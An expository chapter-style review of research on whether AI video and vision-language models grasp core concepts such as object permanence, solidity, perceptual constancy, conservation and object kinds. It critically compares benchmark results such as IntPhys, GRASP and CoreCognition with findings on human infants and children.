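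## Objects that persist, move continuously and stay solid

A person who asks a robot to put a cup away takes for granted that the cup is one lasting thing. Psychologists divide this assumption into properties they can test separately. Object permanence means the cup still exists while a napkin covers it. Continuity means it travels along an unbroken path. Cohesion means it moves as one connected piece unless something breaks it. Solidity means it cannot pass through the table or occupy the same space as another cup.

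Infants seem to have all four expectations by about five months. *BabyVision* (2026) dates permanence to three or four months, although the rotating-screen experiments, which also required infants to expect solidity, found it at the younger age only in those who habituated quickly. In *Origins of Knowledge* (1992), Spelke and colleagues reported that infants of two and a half months looked longer when a ball rolled behind a screen and appeared on the far side of a barrier. Longer looking is evidence for both solidity and continuity, because an infant who didn't expect solidity could accept that the ball had gone through the barrier, and one who didn't expect continuity could accept that it had jumped past. Evidence for cohesion begins at around three months, when infants look longer if a hand lifts an object by its top and only the top half comes up.

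A program can recognise a cup, or follow it through a video, without expecting objects to persist, move continuously or stay solid. It can do both by finding the patch in each frame that looks most like the cup. This method fails once a napkin hides the cup, so a test of permanence has to examine what the model predicts for the covered spot, or how it responds when the napkin comes off.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

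*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a video model can learn such expectations from ordinary footage. The model tested, V-JEPA, has two encoders and a predictor. One encoder receives a three-second clip with large regions missing, and the other receives the whole clip. The predictor uses the first encoder's features to predict the second encoder's features for the missing regions, and training reduces the average difference between the predicted and actual features. The second encoder's weights follow a running average of the first encoder's and are not trained directly.

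V-JEPA's encoders learn their features along with the predictor, so they can drop unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves. A model that predicts pixels has to account for every detail. Garrido and colleagues therefore compared V-JEPA with VideoMAEv2, which also fills in missing regions but predicts their pixels.

For each of the two video models, the researchers compared average surprise scores for matching possible and impossible videos. They showed two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Gemini did not choose in 10 to 15% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors. They also tested twenty untrained networks to measure how much surface differences between the videos could raise a score.

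| Dataset | Videos | V-JEPA's accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Simple simulated scenes | 98% | 95–99% |
| GRASP | Simulated scenes, more properties | 66% | 64–68% |
| InfLevel | Real objects on film | 62% | 60–63% |

VideoMAEv2 and both vision-language models did only slightly better than the untrained networks. To get the best score, Garrido and colleagues chose separately for each property how many frames each model saw before predicting. Using one fixed number for all properties lowered V-JEPA's accuracy only a little.

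For the results by property, they trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA on online tutorials. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the untrained networks' accuracy in brackets:

| Property | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 85.7 (51.4) | 70.7 (54.1) | 72.1 (52.5) |
| Continuity | 86.3 (51.2) | 65.0 (55.0) | – |
| Constant shape | 83.7 (51.7) | – | – |
| Constant colour | – | No reliable gain | – |
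| Solidity | – | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| Support | – | 98.1 (58.4) | – |
| Gravity | – | 74.9 (55.3) | No reliable gain |
| Inertia | – | 62.0 (54.3) | – |
| Collision | – | No reliable gain | – |

V-JEPA did well on permanence and continuity, which concern a single object, but showed no reliable sign of understanding solidity on InfLevel or GRASP, the two datasets that tested it. InfLevel's solidity and gravity tests begin by showing the container, because the answer depends on details such as whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA's clips were too short to include that demonstration. When Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every container were intact, V-JEPA improved, but untrained networks did too, so the improvement may come from surface differences. The missing demonstration also cannot explain the result on GRASP, whose solidity tests do not require one.

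Comparing matched videos also hides how little an impossible event changes the surprise score. On IntPhys's permanence scenes, the score averaged about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Within a pair, the impossible video scored about 0.008 higher. The standard deviation between videos was 0.012 to 0.016, so differences between scenes affected the score more than the violation did. Matching cancels out those differences because both videos show the same scene.

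On IntPhys's private test set, ranking videos by their average surprise gave the wrong answer for 0.3% of permanence pairs. The error rate rose to 38% when the possible and impossible videos were chosen at random. Using each video's highest momentary surprise instead reduced this to 19%, compared with 24% for people's ratings. A robot watching a kitchen sees only one course of events, so the comparison between randomly chosen videos is closer to the problem it would face.

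### IntPhys 2

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which left the benchmark little room to distinguish between better models. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with photorealistic scenes, complex lighting and cameras that may turn away from an object and back again. Its 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long, test permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability, the principle that objects keep their shape and structure. Immutability is the closest of these to cohesion, but differs from it because an object can change shape without breaking apart.

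Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls along a path, with or without bricks in its way, and either continues straight or changes course. Changing course is possible only if there are bricks to hit, and continuing straight is possible only if there are none. If a model's prediction error rises whenever the ball changes course, the model gets the pair without bricks right and the pair with bricks wrong, for a score of 50%. The original IntPhys has the same design, so such a bias cannot explain V-JEPA's success there.

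To measure human performance, Bordes and colleagues first showed people ten possible videos and then had them rate the plausibility of others from 1 to 4. The majority among three raters decided the answer. The models' results include those of Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
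| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The main-set scores overstate the models' performance because each is the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. If a model guessed on all 506 pairs in twelve independent runs, its best run would average 53.6%, which is below V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. On the held-out set, which each model attempted only once, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right. Guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so any advantage V-JEPA 2 has over guessing is small.

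V-JEPA 2's scores for individual properties ranged from 46% for solidity with a fixed camera to 75% for continuity with a moving one. Each score comes from a small group of test items and is again the best of several runs, so neither extreme means much.

Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* compares newer models on the held-out set, which has 344 videos with moving cameras and realistic objects. Its organisers keep the answers private, so developers must submit their model's answers to get a score. The vision-language models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

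### Asking about the same events in words

A vision-language model may misjudge an impossible event simply because it failed to perceive what happened. *GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) checks for this with a two-level benchmark. Level 1 has six tests of visible facts: an object's shape and colour, whether a ball is moving, its direction, its position relative to a barrier, and the order of several objects on a table. Level 2 has 16 tests from the infant literature, covering eight concepts that include permanence, continuity and solidity. Each test has 128 possible and 128 impossible videos. The model receives one video and answers yes or no to a question such as whether the ball's trajectory is plausible.

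The seven model versions tested, all from 2023, scored about 50% or less on Level 1 when asked simple yes-or-no questions. Some answered "yes" to everything. When the models first had to answer an open question about the video, the best score rose to 84% for colour and 81% for shape, but scores for direction stayed close to chance. On Level 2, every model was at or below chance, while people got about 80% right.

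We can learn little about these models' concept of continuity from their Level 2 failures, because a model that can't identify which way a ball is rolling is unlikely to detect that the ball has jumped. Jassim and colleagues also gave some language models written descriptions of the Level 2 events. GPT-4 judged 75% of them correctly, while the versions of Video-LLaMA they tested got between 50 and 54%. A model can therefore learn from text that objects don't vanish, whether or not it can apply this to visual input.

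Passing Level 1 would rule out the simplest reason for failing Level 2, but it would not guarantee that a model had tracked a whole Level 2 event. Newer vision-language models still seem to do relatively poorly on permanence. *WorldBench* (2026) tested five models from the Qwen and Gemini families, and all did worst on scenes about permanence.

Researchers also test video models on GRASP's Level 2 by comparing surprise scores within pairs of videos. However, Jassim and colleagues designed the videos to be judged one at a time, and some pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics. These differences probably explain why Garrido's untrained networks scored between 54 and 58% on several properties. Modest scores are therefore hard to interpret. For example, *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports an average of 57.8% for a video model with additional training on physical measurements over time, 2.2 percentage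 points more than a comparable model trained only on video.

### From 98% to near chance

A general concept of permanence should apply to a vase in a sunlit room as well as to a ball on a bare floor. People had no difficulty with the scenes in IntPhys 2, but V-JEPA's lead over guessing fell from 48 points on IntPhys to 4 on IntPhys 2. Unfamiliar-looking scenes are unlikely to be the reason, since V-JEPA learned from real footage, which IntPhys 2 resembles more than IntPhys does. The simplest explanation is that V-JEPA had learned expectations that hold in simple scenes, without learning a general concept of an object. But a model could also have the concept and be unable to use it under the conditions of the test.

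Short memory is the most obvious obstacle. V-JEPA usually processes 16 frames at a time, which covers 2.1 seconds at the 7.5 frames per second used for IntPhys. If an object stays hidden for six seconds, no window contains both its disappearance and the moment it should reappear, so its failure to return cannot raise the surprise score. Spreading 16 frames over six seconds would leave fewer than three per second, so a ball that crosses the picture in one second would appear in only two or three frames. IntPhys 2 makes this trade-off worse because it hides objects for longer than earlier benchmarks do. Garrido and colleagues also suspect that a low frame rate contributes to the poor results on collisions, where the decisive moment is brief.

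Small visual differences may also mask the models' response to the violation. On IntPhys, the violation raised the surprise score by only about 1.4%. Bordes and colleagues included several renderings of the same scene that look identical to people but differ in video compression or drifting clouds, and found that models can be very sensitive to these differences. Camera movement is a weaker explanation, because the video models also scored close to chance when the camera was still.

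### What remains of a hidden object

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2's predictions for the hidden part of a scene. They made pairs of simple animations in which a ball moves in a straight line, then either continues or vanishes. From the moment the two versions diverge, they removed the strip along the ball's path from the model's input, so the model received the same input for both. The predictor filled in the features of the missing strip, and the researchers checked whether these were closer to the version with the ball or the one without it.

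At the moment the strip disappeared, one mid-sized version of V-JEPA 2 predicted features closer to those with the ball than to those without it in 92% of 60 scenes. After 0.27 seconds, it did so in none of them, though a weak trace of the ball remained in its predictions. When the ball had stopped before the strip disappeared, the predictions were closer to the features with the ball in 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible features would have given that result in 97 to 98% of scenes.

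The clip length does not explain this loss, because the model was processing more than four seconds of video at once. Changing the frame rate made little difference. The encoder still held the information, since a probe could tell from its features, throughout the 3.5 seconds tested, whether a closed box contained a ball. But after half a second, the probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes.

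V-JEPA 2's training may explain why the predictor made so little use of this information. Training usually hides a region for the whole clip, so the predictor can often fill it in from its surroundings at the same moment, without using earlier frames. When Xie and Alanwar also removed 90% of the remaining picture, as training does, the mid-sized model kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two sizes did not.

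Further training on natural video also helped. A version of the model trained with regions hidden for the whole clip continued to predict a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. A second version, trained on a mixture that included regions hidden partway through, mostly predicted that the ball had stopped where it was last seen. This second version had learned something like permanence, but not that a moving object keeps moving.

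The same study shows that a high IntPhys score does not require object permanence. The mid-sized V-JEPA 2 scored 84.2% on IntPhys under the study's protocol. Briefly training its predictor on animations of balls inside boxes raised the score to 93.3% and made it predict the hidden ball in every scene. But training on similar animations without boxes, or on animations in which nothing moved, raised the score to about 94%. Even animations that redrew every object at a random position in each frame raised it to 88.7%. Objects in those animations had no continuity, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps familiarity with simple computer graphics. This finding applies to V-JEPA 2 and this scoring method, and does not show how the original V-JEPA reached 98%.

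*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) describes a solidity test that separates an object's motion from whether the event is possible. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at platform height or continues to fall. Across 256 sets of videos, V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, in both settings. Over the opening, this looks like a correct response to an object hanging in mid-air. With the platform, however, the error was lower when the ball passed through solid matter, so a tester who used only the opening would have wrongly concluded that the model was responding to impossible events.

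A violation of continuity can also raise prediction error for more than one reason. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a small model's surprise score rose when an object suddenly moved to a random place. But Hristov and colleagues found that this model's error also rose when an object changed colour, even though nothing had changed physically.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) suggests measuring prediction error only at the place and time where the violation becomes visible. In one set of simulated videos, a V-JEPA model trained on recordings from children's head cameras got about 80% of continuity pairs right when error was measured over the whole picture, but only 54% when it was measured over the relevant part. Much of the model's apparent success therefore came from other parts of the picture. With the same correction, a larger V-JEPA trained on ordinary video improved from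 about 68% to 73% on continuity.

### Whether object concepts have to be built in

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can come to understand intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. V-JEPA was given no representation of objects, yet it did better on IntPhys's private test set than an earlier system whose designers had supplied object outlines. The earlier system chose the wrong video in 12% of permanence pairs and 41% of continuity pairs, while V-JEPA's average surprise score was wrong in less than 1% of either. The result also held after large changes to the model. A version with 115 million parameters (adjustable settings) still scored over 85%, and hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by only about five points.

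To find out how much video V-JEPA needed, researchers trained it on samples from HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials with about 15 years of footage. With only 128 hours, which the paper describes as one week of video, it still got more than 70% of pairs right on each IntPhys property. But training always processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the model went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. An infant who is awake for eight hours a day has had roughly 1,100 hours of experience by four and a half months. That is over eight times as much distinct material as the 128-hour sample, but less than 0.5% of the total that V-JEPA processed.

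The kind of footage also mattered. V-JEPA performed close to chance when trained on short clips of actions such as throwing or uncovering something, although that collection was also much smaller than the full tutorial collection.

Recordings from children's head cameras allow a closer comparison with infants. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) takes the opposite view from Garrido and colleagues and tests its model on IntPhys 2. According to Xu and Cai, the model learned from three children's recordings and had limited success. This is weak evidence against learning from video, because models trained on far more footage also score close to chance on IntPhys 2.

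Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA on recordings from children aged 6 to 36 months, for the equivalent of about 1,500 hours. Early in training, it got 66 of 150 pairs right using the whole picture and 71 using only the relevant part, both below half. Later training improved its accuracy only modestly. But the publicly released V-JEPA they used for comparison had processed about 100 times as many clips, so their model's low accuracy could be due to the amount of training rather than the child's point of view.

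V-JEPA's success on IntPhys shows that a network can learn to distinguish some possible events from impossible ones without built-in knowledge of objects, but infants may do it differently. As an alternative to inborn object concepts, Baillargeon proposed an inborn mechanism that learns from only a few observations. V-JEPA also starts with a learning mechanism, chosen by its designers, but it needed far more than a few observations. The pixel predictor's poor results suggest that the choice of mechanism matters, although its training data also differed.

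V-JEPA's training videos may contain too few clear cases of objects blocking one another, so its failures also don't show that an understanding of solidity has to be inborn. Garrido and colleagues also suggest that a system may need to handle objects to learn how they interact. Infants probably don't need to handle objects first, because the two-and-a-half-month-olds in Spelke's experiment responded to a ball passing a barrier, and most infants can't reach for things at that age.

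## Telling how a thing is from how it looks

A person who asks a robot for the largest of three bowls wants the one that is actually largest, even if a smaller one is closer to the camera and takes up more of the picture. An image records how things look from one place at one moment, but most goals are about how things are. Psychologists have named several of the abilities people use to infer how things are from how they look.

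Perceptual constancy is seeing an object's size, shape and colour as unchanged when distance, angle or light alters its appearance. As a ball flies away across a park, its image shrinks, but onlookers still see a ball of the same size. Conservation is the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its shape, arrangement or container changes. Piaget tested it with the liquid task, in which young children judge the amount of liquid in two differently shaped glasses by its height. Perspective taking is working out what someone sees from a different position. In Piaget's three-mountain task, a child sits at one side of a model landscape and a doll at another, and the child is asked to choose the picture that shows the doll's view. Young children tend to choose the picture that shows their own view.

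Constancy develops in infancy, whereas Piaget's theory places conservation and perspective taking in a stage that begins at about seven. Children of that age can answer questions, so testers can ask a vision-language model much the same questions. But the model's training data may include the answers, because descriptions of the liquid task are common and the amount stays the same in all of them.

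### Twelve abilities

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) presented CoreCognition, a benchmark of 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* at the machine learning conference ICML. They tested 230 vision-language models. Each question comes with one picture, several pictures or a video. Many models favour a certain answer position, such as option A, so the researchers asked every question several times, rotating the options by one place each time, and scored the share of correct answers. They also collected answers from 20 people online.

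The models date from 2024 and 2025. The best of them was OpenAI's o1, which averaged 74.9% against people's 87.0%. The table gives the scores in per cent, grouped by the stage in which Piaget's theory places each ability:

| Ability | Stage | People | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | Infancy | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Continuity | Infancy | 78.9 | 64.0 |
| Permanence | Infancy | 88.1 | 57.0 |
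| Understanding positions and distances | Infancy | 75.6 | 61.2 |
| Perceptual constancy | Infancy | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Intuitive physics | From about 7 | 91.5 | 75.5 |
| Perspective taking | From about 7 | 92.0 | 55.2 |
| Conservation | From about 7 | 88.9 | 78.4 |
| Categories and subcategories | From about 7 | 71.9 | 75.5 |
| Understanding intentions | From about 11 | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Mechanical reasoning | From about 11 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
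| Tool use | From about 11 | 91.9 | 98.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are worst at the abilities children acquire first, and that these abilities improve least as models get larger. The scores of o1 only partly fit this conclusion. It scored within seven points of people on object boundaries and within three on constancy, both of which children acquire in infancy. It fell furthest behind people on permanence and perspective taking.

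The permanence questions require more than infants have to do. Li and colleagues deliberately made them harder than the usual tests for children because the models have as much knowledge as educated adults. In one type, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. A model could represent the ball as still existing but lose track of which cup it is under. o1's score of 57% is therefore good evidence that it had trouble following hidden objects, but weaker evidence that it lacked a concept of object permanence.

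Difficulty with video may also contribute to the models' poor results on permanence. Questions about tool use need only a single picture, but fewer than ten of the permanence questions can be answered from one. The overall pattern was similar for models that accept single pictures, several pictures or video, but the benchmark has too few single-picture questions on permanence to separate difficulty with hidden objects from difficulty with video.

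Perspective taking was the one ability at which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Li and colleagues suspect that larger models are more biased towards their own viewpoint. A simpler possibility is that models struggle with the mental rotation that the three-mountain task requires. Even a child who knows that the doll sees something different must mentally rotate the landscape to find the right picture. The models in LEVANTE-bench were near chance at mental rotation, and a model that poor at it would fail the task whether or not it understood that views differ.

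The models seem to have had some of the knowledge without using it. The most effective prompt the researchers tried was a short explanation of the ability being tested, which raised average accuracy by over 6%, but a household robot won't be given such an explanation before each task.

### A bridge that really narrows

Testers need to interpret right answers as carefully as wrong ones, because a model can reach a right answer through a shortcut. For example, a tester might show a photograph taken from one end of a long, straight bridge, in which the bridge gets narrower towards the horizon, and ask whether the bridge itself does. Someone with perceptual constancy would say no, but so would a model that has only learned that the answer to questions about such photographs is "it only looks that way". Nobody can tell this shortcut from the real ability by using ordinary photographs.

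Li and colleagues separate the two with a method they call concept hacking. They alter a picture so that the same question has the opposite answer, and leave everything irrelevant alone. In the altered bridge picture, the viewing angle and the surroundings are the same, but the bridge really does taper. The researchers made 45 such pairs. Each pair has four possible outcomes:

| Ordinary bridge | Tapering bridge | What the model may be doing | Li and colleagues' reading |
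|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Judging the real width | Has the concept |
| Right | Wrong | Saying "same width" every time | Shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | Saying "narrower" every time, as the picture looks | Lacks the concept |
| Wrong | Wrong | Getting both widths wrong | Lacks the concept |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, clearly took the shortcut. When shown the bridge that really does taper, it said that converging lines create the illusion of narrowing, an explanation that would have been correct for almost any other photograph of a bridge.

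A model that gets only the ordinary bridge right might be using a shortcut, or it might have the concept of constancy but perceive the picture too imprecisely to detect the taper. The width of an object in a picture is proportional to its real width divided by its distance. A bridge that is 10 metres wide throughout therefore looks a fifth as wide at 100 metres as it does at 20. If it tapers to 5 metres by the 100-metre point, it looks a tenth as wide there. The bridge appears to narrow with distance in both pictures, so telling them apart takes a good estimate of how far away the far end is. People did about equally well on both versions, so the pictures contain enough information for human vision.

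Most models scored above chance but below people on both the ordinary and the altered pictures. Some did well on the ordinary ones and worse than chance on the altered ones, and others did the reverse. Li and colleagues conclude that as models grow, they rely on shortcuts or keep their deficits rather than move towards understanding.

Their evidence for this is thin. They report that a model's susceptibility did not follow its size or overall score in any simple way. Many of the models that relied on shortcuts were small and weak, but GPT-4o relied on them too. The test also has only 45 pairs, and on most sets of that size a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score anywhere between about 57% and 83%. Separate averages for the two kinds of picture also don't show how often a model got both pictures in a pair right. A model that scored 70% on the ordinary pictures and 50% on the altered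 ones could have done so in anywhere from 20% to 50% of pairs.

The experiment establishes that some models, including one of the strongest of 2024, gave the usual answer when the picture called for the unusual one. Measuring how large this effect is, and whether it is larger in bigger models, required a larger set of pairs.

### Conservation with something left behind

Conservation suits such a test well, because the usual answer never varies. An early study, *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (2024), found that models generally did well on questions about pouring and rearranging but often failed when they had to compare two quantities. A model that can't tell which of two amounts is larger probably doesn't understand that an amount has stayed the same.

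Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, made 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same and gave each a twin in which it changes:

| Quantity | What happens in the video | What happens in its twin |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Someone spreads out one of two rows of coins | A coin joins the row as well |
| Length | Someone moves one of two straws | The straw is extendable and changes length |
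| Volume | Someone pours liquid into a glass of another shape | Much of the liquid stays in the first glass |
| Size | Someone reshapes a lump of playdough | Much of the playdough stays in the person's hand |

The 112 models saw between 3 and 16 frames of each video and chose among three answers, such as "the upper row has more coins", "the lower row has more coins" and "they are the same". Six people answered a sample of the same questions. The table gives some of the scores in per cent, with two simple strategies for comparison:

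| | Quantity unchanged | Quantity changed | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 45.4 | 37.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 1B (MPO version) | 96.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| Always "the same" | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The InternVL model with about a billion parameters answered "the same" to almost everything, and no model scored higher on the videos where the quantity didn't change. It would have ranked first in a test of conservation alone, like the ones Piaget gave children, but its average over both kinds of video put it 20th out of 112.

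Across all the models, those that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed. Luo and colleagues count only three models that got both versions of a question right more often than chance, but they set chance at 33.3%, the rate for guessing one question correctly. Guessing gets both right 11.1% of the time, and 27 of the 112 models beat that.

The best models did respond to the change. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "the same" for 94% of the unchanged quantities and no more than 56% of the changed ones, so it cannot have ignored the video. For the small InternVL model, the figures were 96% and at most 98%. The paper's title is therefore too strong for the leading models of 2025. Even so, Gemini was wrong about more than half of the quantities that changed, while people were almost never wrong about them.

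To find out where the preference for "the same" came from, Luo and colleagues gave 62 models plain white pictures in place of the frames. The models answered "the same" 72% to 86% of the time, depending on the group of trials. With no pictures at all, the range was 68% to 74%, so the wording of the question was evidently enough to suggest the answer. With real videos of unchanged quantities, the models answered "the same" only about 60% of the time. A higher liquid level or a longer row may have led some of them away from the right answer, which is the mistake young children make.

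The researchers examined one small model more closely and found that it was more confident when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it correctly reported a change. That model, at least, was not choosing "the same" because it was unsure.

None of the remedies the researchers tried worked. Showing the models more frames did not reliably improve accuracy, and frames that people had picked as the most informative were worse than evenly spaced ones for volume and playdough. Asking the models to describe the events first lowered their accuracy on number and length. The researchers also added a definition of conservation to the question for 12 models, but accuracy on the changed quantities stayed very low.

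When given written descriptions of the videos, the models shifted from answering "the same" to answering "different" on volume and playdough, whether or not anything had changed. This doesn't rule out errors in visual perception, even though the models were working from text, because another model wrote the descriptions and may have left out the liquid in the first glass.

Among models with 1 to 76 billion parameters, larger ones did no better on unchanged quantities and somewhat better on changed ones. This bears on the earlier claim about shortcuts, because larger models should have done worse on changed quantities if they relied more on answering "the same".

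In *Interview with William Yijiang Li* (Smith, 2026), Li, who worked on both benchmarks, says that models may know a physical rule and still fail to apply it as a scene changes. Results on the coin task suggest that part of the problem is more basic. Each row starts with three to eight coins, and both rows are fully visible in the last frame, so anyone who can count can answer without understanding conservation. Wrong answers on this task are mostly evidence of poor counting or of not looking. The volume and playdough videos test conservation more directly, because the last frame alone isn't enough to answer the question.

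### Scores from 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 cover newer models. *BabyVision*, from January, has 388 visual puzzles of 22 kinds, such as mazes, tangled lines, matching shadows and piles of blocks. Despite the name, the puzzles come from material for children under 12, not from research on infants. Sixteen adults got 94.1% right, Gemini 3 Pro got 49.7% and GPT-5.2 got 34.4%. The hardest task for models was counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden. The best model score on it was 20.5%, while the adults made no mistakes.

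Twenty children in each of four age groups, all from one school, took a short version of the benchmark with 20 questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the average three-year-old but about 20 percentage points below the average six-year-old, and most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds. Twenty points is four questions on this version, so the comparison with six-year-olds is rough. The gap between Gemini and the adults was measured on the whole benchmark, so it is much more reliable.

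The other benchmark is about what a scene implies. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 522 questions about photographs and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Three reviewers had to agree on each answer, and only 15% of the questions people wrote for the benchmark were kept. The researchers rejected any question that a sharp close-up would answer at once. Models reply in their own words, and another model checks the reply against a list of required points.

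People got 93.1% right. The best of the 25 models in the October paper, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Without the pictures it got only 6.6%, so general knowledge contributed little. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon is slightly ahead at 55.4%, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The gap between models and people is closing quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, while OpenAI's Sol models rose from 31.2% in version 6 to 46.6% in version 6.1. Extra thinking time improved scores less reliably. At the highest settings, GPT-6 Astra did better on some kinds of question and worse on others.

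### Concepts or eyesight

Why a model fails matters to the person instructing it. Suppose a parent asks a robot to pour two children equal amounts of juice. A robot that sees poorly may misjudge a level, but it means the same thing by "equal" as the parent does, and a closer look can correct the error. A robot with an ontology mismatch might instead treat equal height as equal amount. Even with perfect eyesight, it would pour unequal amounts whenever the glasses differ in shape.

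One way to tell these failures apart is to improve the view and see which mistakes remain. *ResVision* (2026) did this on 29 benchmarks, including BabyVision, with four models from 2026, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Flash. Software enlarged each picture according to how much fine detail it contained. The models could then zoom in on parts of it, and received the whole picture again with each close-up. Their average score across the benchmarks rose from about 72% to about 76%. The models had no further training, so they can't have acquired a new concept. Part of the small gain may come from the extra reasoning steps that zooming gives a model. The remaining mistakes need not concern concepts of objects, because the benchmarks also cover subjects such as mathematics and medicine.

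The same work tested Qwen 3.8 on pictures of strips containing 6 to 20 objects. The model's vision encoder divides a picture into patches, and each strip spanned ten of them. With fewer than ten objects, the model counted correctly at least 93% of the time. With ten it was right in 27% of cases, and with more than ten it was never right. Yet a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output identified the correct number every time, so the information had reached the language model, which failed to use it.

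BabyVision proposes a similar explanation: models turn what they see into language before they reason about it, and lose whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an outline. Training a small Qwen model on 1,400 similar puzzles raised its score from 13.1% to 17.9%. The model improved in every category except tracing lines and paths, which is probably the hardest to do in words. The counting experiment shows that models can also lose information that is easy to put into words, such as a number.

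Poor visual perception of this kind could explain many of the failures in this section, including the miscounted coins, the liquid left in the first glass and perhaps the tapering bridge. It doesn't explain why a model answers "the same" with great confidence when asked about a white rectangle. That model is answering from the wording of the question, so better perception would not change its answer.

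Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers to their questions by cause. They attribute 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't show, and 5% to reasoning. These groups only roughly separate failures of eyesight from failures of concepts. The researchers count overlooking a decisive visual clue, the most common single cause at 21%, as a failure of inference. Counting it as perception would raise that group's share to 74%. Conversely, their perception group includes misjudging whether one thing fits into another, which depends on working out real sizes from apparent ones.

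Their tests with tools are more informative. The researchers let four models work on 388 of the questions inside programs in which they could manipulate the pictures, for example by zooming in. Claude Opus 5 improved from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%. The table shows what happened to the main kinds of mistake, added up over the four models:

| Mistake | Without tools | With tools |
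|---|---|---|
| Wrong object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Overlooked clue | 154 | 110 |
| Wrong size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Wrong facing direction | 117 | 93 |
| Overlap in the picture taken for alignment in space | 102 | 101 |

Every kind of mistake became less common except the last. Two things can overlap in a photograph because they touch or because one is far behind the other, and enlarging the photograph does not show which.

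Modern versions of the three-mountain task, which ask what a scene looks like from another position, support the same conclusion. Reasoning from the wrong viewpoint caused only 9% of the failures. Misreading which way something faces caused 28%, errors about lines of sight 23%, and mistaking overlap for alignment 19%. Most of these models seem to have identified whose view the question was about but misjudged the layout of the scene.

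Models that confuse overlap with alignment may still have the right concept but too little information about depth. Concept hacking could settle this with two photographs of a cup in front of a wall, one with the cup touching the wall and one with it a metre away. Shadows would make the difference clear to people. A model that gives the same answer for both, even after examining the shadows closely, is mistaking how the cup looks in the picture for where it actually is.

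## Which things count as the same kind

A robot that puts cups away needs more than the concept of a lasting, solid thing. It has to treat a mug, a teacup and a plastic beaker as cups, and a sugar bowl as something else. People also use concepts like "cup" to tell where one thing ends and the next begins, which is called individuation, and whether a thing is the same one as before. This lets them count things and keep track of them. Psychologists call such concepts sortals.

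Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, distinguish two levels of sortal in adult thought. The most general is the physical object, which people individuate by its position and path. More specific sortals, such as "dog" or "car", add further criteria. If someone smashes a cup, all the material is still there but the cup is gone. A model could therefore have the concept of an object without the concept of a cup.

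### Two objects or one

Piaget and Quine held that babies and young children lack the logical resources for sortals. Carey argued in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?* (1994) that even young infants have at least one, the physical object. *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* (1999) describes part of the evidence, which comes from a display with two screens separated by a gap. An object comes out to the left of the left-hand screen and goes back behind it. Then an identical object comes out to the right of the right-hand screen and goes back, and nothing crosses the gap. Four-month-olds infer that there are two objects, and they can't be relying on appearance because the objects look the same.

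Xu and Carey tested the opposite situation, in which only a change of kind shows that there are two objects. A duck comes out from one side of a single wide screen and goes back behind it, and then a ball does the same on the other side. After several repetitions, an experimenter removes the screen to reveal either both objects or only one. Twelve-month-olds are surprised to see only one object, but 10-month-olds are not.

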